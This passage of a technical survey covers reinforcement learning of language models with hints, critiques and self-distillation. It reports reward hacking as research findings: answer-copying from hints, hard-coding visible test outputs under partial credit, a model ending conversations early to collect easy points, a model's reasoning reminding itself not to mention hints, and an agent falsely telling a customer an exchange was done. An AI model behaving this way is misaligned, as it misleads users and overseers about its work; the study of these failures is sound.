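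### Could more varied guessing produce the same rise?

GPQA questions have four options, which makes pass@1024 a misleading measure. A model that knows no science and picks an option at random each time would average 25% with one attempt and almost exactly 100% with 1,024. A model that knows just as little but always picks the same option for a given question would average 25% in both cases.

The untrained Llama did worse than that random guesser. On about a third of the questions, it never gave the right option in 1,024 attempts, so it must have kept choosing the same wrong options or failed to give a usable answer. Training that only made it vary its choices or give usable answers more often would raise pass@1024 without teaching it any science. If the probability of choosing the right option rose from 0.01% to 0.3% per attempt, the chance of choosing it at least once in 1,024 attempts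 would rise from about 10% to 95%.

This rise can happen without information about which option is right, because the neglected wrong options can become more likely by the same amount. The argument from information therefore doesn't apply to it.

Single-attempt accuracy on GPQA fits the guessing explanation. It was 28.0% after GRPO, 28.3% after NuRL with the model's own hints, and 28.4% with hints from OpenAI's o4-mini. The o4-mini hints raised pass@1024 by more than 31 points but single-attempt accuracy by less than half a point. A 3B model is unlikely to have learned to solve 95% of graduate-level science questions if its single-attempt accuracy is still only about three points above chance.

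These figures don't prove that all of the gain was guessing. If 12 questions went from never solved to solved 1% of the time, average accuracy would rise by only 0.06 points. A better test would be to count how often the model chose each option before and after training. If it had learned some science, the right options would gain more than the wrong options it had rarely chosen before. It would also help to read the reasoning behind the rare right answers, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics.

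The other tests give mixed support. On Date Understanding, single-attempt accuracy rose from 57.1% to 61.7%. More varied guessing can't explain that rise, so the model evidently improved at the task. However, the test's questions also usually come with a short list of options, so more varied guessing could still explain the rise in pass@1024. On MATH500, where a model must write the answer itself, neither GRPO nor NuRL raised pass@1024. But the untrained model had already solved 96.4% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, leaving only 18 unsolved.

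The share of training questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly at least once before any hint also rose under NuRL, from about 66% to 70%, while it stayed near 66% under GRPO. This shows that practice with hints affected answers given without them. It can't show that the gain extends to new questions, because the model saw the same questions repeatedly and had only a few attempts at each.

### Search results as feedback

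*PASS@(k,T)*, a measure from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), separates two ways of giving an agent more chances. Here k is the number of independent runs and T is the number of times the agent can consult its environment in each run. The measure is otherwise calculated like pass@k.

The limit T matters because an agent can find some information only after finding something else. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must look up the director's name before it can search for the person. An agent limited to one search per run can't do this, however many times it runs, unless it already knows one of the facts.

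The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions that each require two searches. The search tool covered ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant, and the reward depended only on the final answer. They then ran the original and trained agents 64 times on each of 300 test problems, allowing up to five searches per run where the tool was available.

| Test set (100 problems each) | Original solved | Trained solved | Gained | Lost |
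|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The training included no mathematics, so mathematics problems served as the control. Three of them went from unsolved to solved and three from solved to unsolved, which gives an idea of how many changes to expect by chance.

Five gains against one loss is weak evidence, because if each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, at least five would be gains 11% of the time. Pooling the two search categories gives ten gains and two losses, and at least ten gains would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The trained agent probably did solve more problems than the original within 64 runs. The paper also claims that the original agent couldn't solve the new problems "at any sampling budget", which 64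 runs can't establish.

The paper's own analysis is also evidence against a new ability. Neither agent gained much from more than two searches, so training didn't teach longer chains of searches. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning reweighted strategies the original agent already had, favouring those that more often led to a right answer.

More varied behaviour could explain some of the gain here as well. On the dependent searches, the trained agent was slightly worse than the original with one run (33.5% against 36.3%) and did better only from about four runs. Its 64 runs contained an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches per problem, compared with 40.1 for the original. A third agent, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, produced only 14.7 and solved 73 problems. The three agents rank in the same order for variety and for problems solved.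 An agent that draws different conclusions from the same ten paragraphs has more chances to reach the right one, even though these questions, unlike four-option questions, don't list the possible answers.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about critiques, because its feedback consists of search results, which the agent also receives after training. It compares agents before and after training on rewards, not agents trained with and without feedback.

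### Self-critique and self-written tests

Zhang and colleagues measured pass@k for Critique-GRPO with Qwen3-8B as its own critic. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, Critique-GRPO scored higher than GRPO at every k they tested from 1 to 256. Guessing is a smaller problem here than on GPQA, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But each test has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points.

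A method can beat GRPO at large k without expanding what the model can solve, because GRPO often lowers pass@k there and the other method may simply lower it less. Zhang and colleagues found that Critique-GRPO kept Qwen2.5-7B's answers more varied than GRPO did, which would have this effect. They regard the variety as useful exploration, and their curves show that Qwen3-8B's high pass@k did not come with lower single-attempt accuracy. On AIME 2024, that accuracy, averaged over repeated answers, was 60.0% with Critique-GRPO and 53.3% with GRPO.

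Jin and colleagues compared the pass@k of ReVeal, the method in which a model writes its own tests, with that of the untrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench, ReVeal scored higher for every k from 1 to 128. A model trained on single answers also started ahead of the untrained model, but its lead shrank as k grew and disappeared by 128. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

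The comparison also favours ReVeal because each of its samples could include up to six rounds of writing and running code, while the other models wrote one program per sample. ReVeal therefore used more computation and received the output of its own tests, although only the last program in each sample counted. At k = 128, it could write up to 768 programs, so a fairer baseline would give the untrained model 768 samples or the same rounds of testing and revision.

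In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, Jin and colleagues take the higher pass@k as a sign of "stronger exploration" that expands what the base model can do. The result supports this claim for the model together with a Python interpreter. That ability is useful, since programmers usually have an interpreter, but the result doesn't show that the model would find more solutions without running code. The training also drew on outside knowledge, since it used correct reference solutions to determine which of the model's tests were valid.

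### When the critic is the stronger model

The largest gains from text feedback came when a critic with 235 billion parameters gave feedback to a learner with 8 billion. Song and colleagues allowed each critique up to 200 words. By common estimates, English carries about one bit per letter, so such a critique can hold on the order of a thousand bits, dozens of times the 13 bits in the example above. In the grid puzzle where the critique listed every cell of the route, the solution was four moves long. Each move had four possible directions, so eight bits are enough to specify the solution.

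As described earlier, the learner did worse when bare verdicts replaced the critiques. The text of the critiques therefore mattered, but this result doesn't show whether it helped by diagnosing mistakes or by giving away solutions. If it gave away solutions, the experiment resembles training a small model to imitate a stronger one, which Yue and colleagues had already found can expand what the small model solves.

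Pass@k can miss a real expansion in what a model can solve, as well as indicate a false one, and it would be a poor test on some of these puzzles. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with five islanders has only 32 possible answers, so 64 random guesses per puzzle would solve 87% of such puzzles. Llama's accuracy on first answers rose from 5.8% before training, not far above the 3.1% expected from guessing, to 80.2% after self-distillation. That rise is strong evidence of a new skill, even though pass@k at large k could show almost no change.

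A stronger critic isn't always necessary. Qwen3-8B gained almost as much from its own critiques, written with access to the correct answers, as from GPT-4o's. The new information came from those answers, which the model then explained in its critiques. Without access to the answers, its advantage over GRPO was about half as large.

NuRL most directly measures what a stronger helper adds, because Chen and colleagues changed only who wrote the hints. The table shows the average gain in single-attempt accuracy over GRPO across the six tests.

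| Model | Own hints | o4-mini's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.6 points | +3.4 points |
| OctoThinker-3B | +1.8 points | +3.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 points | +1.4 points |

About half of the gain did not require the stronger model, although the answer key was still necessary. These gains are far smaller than those on Song and colleagues' puzzles, and it would be wrong to apply the same proportion there. Before training, even the 235-billion-parameter critic's advice didn't improve Llama's second attempts on the grid puzzle. Llama's own critiques would probably have been even less useful, at least at the start. Repeating the puzzle experiments with Llama as the critic, once with the answer key and once without, would show how much of the new skill depended on the larger model.

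## When the feedback gives the answer away

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 75,600 has, and all eight of its attempts fail. The trainer adds "The answer is 120" to the prompt and samples again. The model writes half a page of muddled arithmetic, ends with 120 and gets a score of 1. The checker compares only the last number with the answer key, so an attempt that split 75,600 into prime factors and counted the combinations would get the same score. GRPO then makes everything in the muddled attempt more likely. The model got the right number only by copying it from the prompt, which it can't do when a user asks a question without giving the answer.

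In Phan and colleagues' simulated task, a policy trained with full solutions in its prompt did no better than guessing when the solutions were removed. With real language models, the damage depends mainly on how much the hint reveals and whether it stays in the prompt during the update.

### Four kinds of hint

Chen and colleagues tested this in NuRL, their method that gives hints only after every attempt at a question has failed. They compared four kinds of hint. The table lists them from least to most revealing, with an example of each for the divisor question.

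| Kind of hint | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract cue | The knowledge needed, without details of the solution | "The exponents in the prime factorisation determine the number of divisors." |
| Partial steps | The first quarter of a worked solution | "First divide 75,600 by 2 as often as possible." |
| Explanation | An argument for why the answer is right | "75,600 = 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7, so it has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 divisors." |
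| Answer | The answer, with a request to reason independently | "I was told the answer is 120." |

The more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model performed without hints. Abstract cues worked best and partial steps slightly less well. Explanations came third, partly because some gave the answer away indirectly, for example by noting that a calculation did not match the known answer and that another method was needed. Revealing the answer did severe harm, because the model often learned to output the number it had been given. The prompt included an instruction not to accept the answer blindly, but the reward was the same whether or not the model followed it.

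Chen and colleagues also tested when to give hints, using abstract cues and Llama-3.2-3B. The first row of the table is ordinary GRPO.

| Hints start | Questions with hints | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| At the beginning | All | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| At the beginning | Only those with no right answer | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| After GRPO stops improving | All | 53.1% | 26.6% |
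| After GRPO stops improving | Only those with no right answer | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Only the last schedule beat ordinary GRPO, and its lead on GPQA amounted to less than one question. Giving hints on every question lowered the MATH500 score by more than three points, even though the hints were abstract. Chen and colleagues suggest that unnecessary hints interfere with learning to solve problems independently. A model that always trains with hints also gets little practice on questions without them, which it will face in use. The last schedule requires an initial GRPO run and up to eight extra attempts at each failed question.

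### Why the answer did no harm in Critique-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues also showed models the correct answers during training, but this did no such damage and barely helped. Adding the correct answer to a bare verdict raised Critique-GRPO's average from 44.62% to 45.30% for Qwen2.5-7B and by even less for Qwen3-8B. Without the three additional problems it solved on AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-7B's average would have fallen.

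The main difference between NuRL and Critique-GRPO is probably the prompt used for the update. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) describes NuRL as training the model with the hint in the prompt and relying on the shared weights to carry the benefit over to questions without hints. An update can then reward the model for looking for an answer in the prompt. Critique-GRPO removes the feedback before the update, so the prompt contains no answer to copy. If the revision copied 120 from the feedback, the update still teaches the model to memorise that answer to this question, but this affects other questions less.

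The model also seldom copied the answer in Critique-GRPO. In the earlier test, only 1.98% of revisions succeeded when the model saw the correct answer, so few copied answers could have entered training. Each group of eight also contained at most one revision, whereas NuRL gives the hint to seven attempts in eight. The shaping function gives almost no weight to a copied number that the model would be very unlikely to produce from the question alone.

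The two experiments also used different models and training questions, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Running Critique-GRPO with the answer left in the prompt during the update would test the first explanation directly.

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses hints that leave out the final answer to train a model that answers questions about images and can run Python code to inspect them. When eight attempts at a question fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it with code. If its solution is right, Gemini turns the important steps into a hint. The model makes eight more attempts with the hint. The trainer then deletes the hint and updates the model on the question alone.

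For each failed question, this procedure needs a strong outside model to solve it and write the hint, plus eight more attempts by the learner. Removing the hint creates the mismatch between prompts that Song and colleagues faced, so a step that only the hint makes likely has a small importance weight. Wang and colleagues report that access to code raised the finished model's accuracy by 1.96 points on average over five tests. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because training also included about 45,000 examples to imitate and a reward that discouraged unnecessary code.

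### Measuring how much a success depends on the hint

Deleting the answer from a hint doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the skill, because a hint can do the hard step and leave only routine work. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure this. If h is the hint, the *hint reliance* of an answer y is

ρ(y) = log π(y | x₀, h) − log π(y | x₀).

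Reliance is the negative logarithm of the importance weight from the section on self-distillation. It is 0 when an answer is equally likely with and without the hint, and about 2.3 when the hint makes the answer ten times as likely. To judge a hint, Xia and colleagues average the reliance over the right answers that the model gives when given the hint.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model only ever gives two correct solutions to the divisor question. Solution A finds the prime factorization, adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results to get 120. Solution B just states that there are 120 divisors. The hint "Start from the prime factors" leads the model to A, and the hint "The answer is 120" leads it to B. The probabilities below are invented.

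| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without a hint | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Probability with its hint | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| How many times likelier with the hint | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| Hint reliance | 2.5 | 7.8 |

GRPO gives A and B the same advantage, +0.75, because about two attempts in eight succeed with either hint. Hint reliance distinguishes them because the model would occasionally have written A without a hint but would hardly ever have written B.

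Xia and colleagues prove that the average reliance ρ̄ has two parts. Let p be the model's success rate without the hint and p_h its success rate with it. Then

ρ̄ = log(p_h / p) + KL(right answers with the hint ‖ right answers without it).

The first part measures how much the hint raises the success rate, and the second measures how much it changes the kind of correct answer the model gives. In the example, the first part is about 2.5 for both hints, because both raise the success rate from 0.0201 to 0.25. The second part is almost zero for the hint about prime factors and 5.3 for the hint that states the answer.

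Since KL is never negative, it follows that

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ̄).

Xia and colleagues call this a transfer result because low reliance on the hint guarantees that the model can already succeed fairly often without it. For the hint about prime factors, the guaranteed success rate is 0.25/12.5, or 0.02, almost exactly the true rate. For the other hint, it is only 0.0001.

The inequality is less informative about training than its name suggests, because it compares two success rates of the same model at the same moment. It doesn't prove that training on the hinted answers will raise the unhinted rate. A large improvement also counts against a hint, because it forces the reliance to be high. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and a good general hint raises that to one in two, the reliance is at least log 500, or 6.2, even if the hint reveals nothing specific. On the hardest questions,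 the hints with the lowest reliance may be those that barely help.

### Training a model to write better hints

Xia and colleagues use hint reliance to train a second model, based on Qwen3-4B, that writes the hints. When all eight of the learner's attempts at a question fail, the hint-writer reads the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The learner makes eight attempts with each. A hint's reward is

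R = [1 − p̂⁸ − (1 − p̂)⁸] · exp(−ρ̂ / T),

where p̂ is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, ρ̂ is the average hint reliance per token, and T is 0.3. A negative ρ̂ counts as zero.

The part in square brackets is the chance that a group with this success rate contains both right and wrong answers. It is zero when every attempt succeeds with the hint, so a hint that always lets the learner copy the answer gets no reward. The second factor favours hints whose successful attempts would still look plausible without the hint. Any hint that reveals the answer or a key calculation, breaks the required format or exceeds the length limit is supposed to get −0.2. The trainer keeps the best hint in the learner's prompt for an ordinary GRPO update, and also uses GRPO to update the hint-writer from the rewards of its four hints.

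In the divisor example, two successes in eight give a first factor of 0.90. If solution A has 60 tokens, its reliance per token is 0.04, which makes the second factor 0.87 and the hint's score 0.78. If solution B has 12 tokens, its reliance per token is 0.65, which makes the second factor 0.11 and the hint's score 0.10, even before the rule against revealing answers is applied.

But dividing by length leaves a loophole. Suppose the learner puts the copied number at the end of 600 tokens that it would have written anyway. The total reliance is still 7.8, but the reliance per token falls to 0.013, and the reward rises to 0.86, more than the good hint earns. Only the rule against revealing the answer then keeps training from favoring the hint that gives it away.

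One printed hint shows that this rule can fail. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is exactly 25, and the trained hint-writer's hint includes the phrase "a result just above 25". The hint must have passed the check, because the learner then attempted the question with it and succeeded about once in eight tries.

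The method still improved the answers the learner gave without hints. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on two tests of science and general knowledge. SAGE is an earlier method in which the learner writes its own hints from the reference solution.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
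| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| Trained hint-writer, no reliance term | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| Trained hint-writer, with reliance term | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

The last two rows are the best evidence about hint reliance, because Xia and colleagues took the GRPO and SAGE results from an earlier paper. The reliance term added 0.8 to 1.8 points. It improved Qwen's scores on all eight tests and Llama's on six. During training, the learner's reliance on hints rose steadily without the term and stayed low with it.

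The term also made the hints shorter and more general. For one geometry problem, the hint-writer trained with the term produced an 18-word hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The version trained without the term produced a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations. The learner succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one, so the safer hint led to fewer correct answers to learn from.

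Each training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, which had fewer questions where every attempt failed. The methods ran for the same number of steps, so GRPO had less computing time. Ordinary GRPO with more attempts per question might close part of the gap.

### Agents that copy their actions

Copying takes other forms when a model acts over many steps. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues studied these forms in three environments in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (October 2026). One was ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it on a countertop. Stronger models completed the training tasks, and the researchers turned records of those runs into hints. The simplest hints listed only the actions, while others added the environment's replies or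 the stronger model's reasoning.

When three Qwen3 models had the list of actions in their prompts, they copied between 71% and 89% of their actions from it word for word. They used the longer hints less sensibly, starting with the hint's last action in 52% to 97% of runs with the environment's replies included. In the pepper shaker task, the model tried to put the shaker on the countertop before picking it up, and the environment replied that nothing had happened.

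In a simulated shop, a 4B model told a customer that an exchange was complete and quoted a $26.48 refund from a hint, but it hadn't called any tool, so no exchange had taken place. The model called no tools in a third of its conversations when the hints included a stronger model's reasoning, compared with 0.7% when the reasoning was left out.

These figures measure what the models did before training, with a hint in the prompt, so they don't show that training taught the models to copy. Zou and colleagues trained the models with a self-teacher, much as in SDPO. The student acted without the hint, so it had nothing to copy.

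After training, the students did well without hints. Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed 10.4% of held-out ALFWorld tasks before training and 71.7% after training with lists of actions as hints. When the hints also included the environment's replies, it reached 86.9%. The model learned less from the lists alone, which were the easiest hints to copy from, but the gain was still large.

To distinguish what a model can copy from what it can learn, Zou and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that completing a task revealed a secret key, and success depended only on the key the agent submitted. With only the correct key in its prompt, the untrained model scored 98.1%. Training with that hint brought no improvement, because one task's key doesn't work for another.

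Replacing the true key in the hint with a false one, while keeping the right actions, changed performance with the hint in the prompt by 25 points but left performance after training about the same. Keeping the true key but replacing the actions with those for another task cut performance after training nearly in half, to 45.0%.

This experiment is a clear counterexample to He and colleagues' rule, which predicts the student's gain from the self-teacher's initial lead. A self-teacher that can copy the answer key has an enormous lead but can't teach the student anything. The rule may hold for hints that don't contain the answer, but a developer can't assume it does without checking whether the hints leak the answer.

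Zou and colleagues suggest screening hints by whether they discourage actual mistakes. A judge model marks up to two mistaken steps in each failed run. They then measure how much the hint lowers the probability of what the student wrote at those steps, and subtract the average effect at the same positions in other runs of the task. This measure correlated positively with performance after training in all nine combinations of model and environment, although the weakest correlation was only 0.10. The correlation between success with the hint in the prompt and performance after training ranged from −0.56 to 0.96.

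Screening requires a capable judge, sample runs for every task and a separate calculation for every candidate hint, but it still takes less compute than training a model on each kind of hint. The benefit can be temporary. In one experiment, the candidate hints were all successful runs by the student. At step 40, choosing among them with this measure scored 5.1 points higher than choosing at random, but the lead disappeared by the end of the third pass through the data.

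A model can also memorise solutions even when it has no hint to copy. AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, had only 90 training tasks. One run that combined GRPO with a self-teacher reached nearly 100% success on those tasks but 39.1% on the test tasks, compared with 42.9% for GRPO alone.

### What remains when the hint is gone

In February 2026, Penaloza and colleagues looked for traces of hints in what models wrote after training. They trained models on customer service and travel planning with three kinds of hint taken from a stronger model's successful runs: its complete tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary written by the model being trained. A program then searched the trained models' messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged".

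The share of runs containing such words rose during training for all three kinds when the prompt included a hint. It did not rise meaningfully without a hint over 300 updates of Qwen3-8B on the customer service task. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each of these words somewhat reduced their use in training without noticeably changing task performance.

So the model did not start mentioning hints it no longer had. But this is weak evidence about copying, because the program can't detect when a model uses a hint without saying so. In one printed run from an early experiment, the model's reasoning includes a reminder not to mention hints.

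Task performance without hints is better evidence that the model learned something useful. On the customer service test, Qwen3-8B scored 3.4% before training, 23.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 31.1% with the best version of the new method, π-Distill. This method trains the model with and without the hint at the same time. For the answers with the hint, it maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π(· | x₀, h) ‖ π(· | x₀)).

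The KL term averages hint reliance over all the hinted answers, right and wrong. Penaloza and colleagues therefore penalise the learner directly for depending on the hint, whereas Xia and colleagues reward a hint-writer for hints that make this dependence unnecessary. The penalty helped reach the best performance in 17 of 21 comparisons, but the best value of β varied, so a developer has to try several.

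A model can also rely too little on the hints. In one version, the researchers trained the model only on answers it wrote while seeing the hint. When the hints contained only the names of tools, the model soon behaved almost identically with and without them, even with β set to zero. It had learned to ignore the hints, and it ended up worse than a model trained without any.

The same version did well with more useful hints. On travel planning, Qwen3-8B reached 44.1% when tested without hints, compared with 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving a hint in the prompt during the update is therefore not always harmful. Unlike the final answer to a mathematics problem, a list of another model's tool calls leaves the learner some reasoning to do, because the list doesn't explain why each call is needed.

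### Test reports that reveal the expected output

Programming feedback can give away answers without any deliberate hint. Suppose a function should average a list of numbers, and a test report shows that it returned 15 for the list 2, 4, 9 instead of the expected 5. The report is useful because it suggests that the function is missing the division by three. But the model can also use it to pass that test by adding a line that returns 5 whenever the list is 2, 4, 9.

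Whether training rewards this trick, known as *hard-coding*, depends on how the reward is calculated from the tests. Suppose the model sees three of ten tests and hard-codes all three. If only a program that passes every test gets a reward, the trick gets none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the program scores 0.3. In a group where the other seven programs score zero, its advantage is about +0.26, so GRPO reinforces it. Partial credit therefore rewards hard-coding even when there are hidden tests, unless the reward leaves out the tests whose expected outputs the model has seen.

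Giving no partial credit would be simpler, but it can keep the model from learning at all, as in the Manufactoria experiment. Keeping partial credit but scoring only hidden tests avoids that problem, but it requires more tests for each problem. A trainer could also report the failing input without the expected output, though this removes much of the information that makes the report useful.

Repeated attempts reveal more of the tests. In the longer run by Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, six rounds of feedback were enough to reveal all 24 strings used for scoring. The seven patterns that failed the later search for counterexamples may not have been hard-coded, since a pattern can fit 24 examples and still be wrong in general. A perfect score on tests the model has seen can't distinguish hard-coding from this kind of error.

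Hard-coding doesn't explain all of the improvement on training problems. The SDPO models that Adhinarta and colleagues trained also did better on unseen test cases for those problems, even though they did no better on new problems.

Penaloza and colleagues caught a model exploiting partial credit during training. The original scoring for their travel planning task checked easy requirements first and checked the hard ones only if the plan met all the easy ones. Qwen3-4B's score rose steadily, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it responded to every request by immediately calling the planning tool with a restatement of the request. This ended the conversation and earned points for the easy requirements.

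The researchers changed the scoring so that each easy requirement led to a related hard one. For example, once the plan included a restaurant, the checker immediately tested whether the restaurant met the traveller's dietary needs. The change required no extra computation during training, but the researchers had to read the model's answers to discover that they needed it.

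## How seeing the answer changes the reasoning that is taught

Training answers can teach a model bad reasoning habits even when they are all correct and none copies the provided solution. A model that writes these answers with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to search for a method or check its steps, so its answers include less searching and checking. Training then teaches that style to a model that will have to find the solution by itself.

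### Shorter answers with less doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the change on 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. This model writes long exploratory reasoning, then a short final write-up. They gave it different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

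| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Doubt words fell from 14 per thousand tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution, so shorter answers don't fully explain why there were fewer of them. The write-up alone, which was about 640 tokens long, greatly improved accuracy but barely changed the style.

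Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers the model had written unaided, and a second copy on 800 correct answers the model had written with the full solution in view.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

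The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, so the second copy may have learned to stop too early. The same group's companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of expressing doubt. The researchers showed the models no solutions and told them to reason without expressing uncertainty. They then trained each of five models on 800 of its own correct answers written this way. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The 7B DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30%, and a 32B version fell from 80% to 43%. The instruction probably shortened the answers too, and it favoured problems that the models could solve without hesitating.

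A written doubt can help because it affects what the model writes next. After "Wait, is that correct?", the model is likely to recheck its work. In the companion paper, researchers cut off failed solutions partway through and inserted a short phrase of this kind, and about 15% of the solutions recovered. When the cut came near the end of a solution, continuing without the phrase almost never led to a recovery.

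But that test used only failed solutions, so every inserted doubt was justified. In the reasoning models' own solutions, the model was on a wrong path in only about a quarter of the cases where doubt alone prompted a correction. Doubt can also make answers worse. In the SCoRe experiments, telling an untrained model that its answer might contain an error led it to change many right answers to wrong ones.

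### SDPO on mathematics

SDPO trains a model towards the predictions of a "self-teacher", the same model with feedback in its prompt. It had produced shorter and more accurate answers in chemistry. Kim and colleagues applied it to about 14,000 mathematics problems, using a correct solution as the feedback. GRPO raised the 7B DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO lowered it by about 41% relative to the original score. When the self-teacher was given only the final write-up of the solution, the score still fell, but by less.

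The Qwen3 models have a *thinking mode*, in which they reason at length before answering. With it on, SDPO cut AIME 2024 accuracy by 46% for the 1.7B model and 12% for the 8B model. With it off, the 8B model fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 but improved from 67% to 73% on the easier AMC 2023, with answers about half as long. GRPO improved much more on both tests by making the answers longer.

One AIME problem shows how an SDPO-trained model can go wrong. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The two digits in each column must add up to 9, and the top row's digits must add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The model derived both conditions but left out the second when counting, and got 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. It tested its reasoning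 on the example in the question, but that grid meets both conditions, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. The GRPO-trained model answered 45, but it did most of its double-checking after reaching that number. The example therefore shows the SDPO-trained model's careless count more clearly than it shows that doubt prevents such mistakes.

The self-teacher's predictions help explain why expressions of doubt disappear. SDPO changes the student's predictions most where the self-teacher disagrees with them. Kim and colleagues found above-average disagreement on every doubt word they measured, up to 6.8 times the average for "Hmm". The effect can also compound during training. When the self-teacher's weights slowly moved toward the student's, answers shortened more and accuracy fell more than with a frozen self-teacher.

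To test whether losing these words causes the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised them in ordinary GRPO, without showing the model a solution. Every doubt word received an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was milder than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but words such as "check" and "might" also have other uses in mathematics. A run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the damage came from disrupting the model's writing generally.

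### Why chemistry gained and mathematics lost

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. A model that has practised a procedure hundreds of times has little need to hesitate over it. The mathematics tests contain problems unlike those in training, so the model has to choose a method and detect when that method fails.

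They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1 to 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened the answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512 problems, shortening the answers further began to keep its training score below GRPO's.

On AIME 2024 and MATH500, which were not part of the training, SDPO hurt performance most when the model had trained on the fewest problems. A small, repetitive training set therefore hides the harm from reasoning with less doubt but doesn't remove it. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, because a model that trains on fewer problems also sees each one more often.

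The chemistry results fit this account. In experiments by Adhinarta and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. However, the SDPO training lowered the model's scores on the other subjects.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

Seeing just the final answer, without a full solution, can be enough to distort the reasoning. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems with two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt's solutions.

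| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH500, so training on its own unaided solutions did no harm. Length doesn't explain the loss from training on solutions written with the answer. Those solutions were shorter, but when Lee and colleagues cut the unaided solutions to the same length and trained on those, the model still scored 95.0%.

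The *answer-first rate* is the share of solutions that mention the correct final answer in the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% without the answer in the prompt and 47.4% with it. This is a rough measure of how the reasoning changed, because a solution can also reach its answer early through valid steps or mention the same number for another reason. But the answer-first solutions were more harmful to train on. A model trained only on the 438 answer-first solutions scored 64.2% on MATH500, compared with 86.2% for one trained on the other 497. Models trained on solutions written without the answer, for the same two groups of problems, scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the gap.

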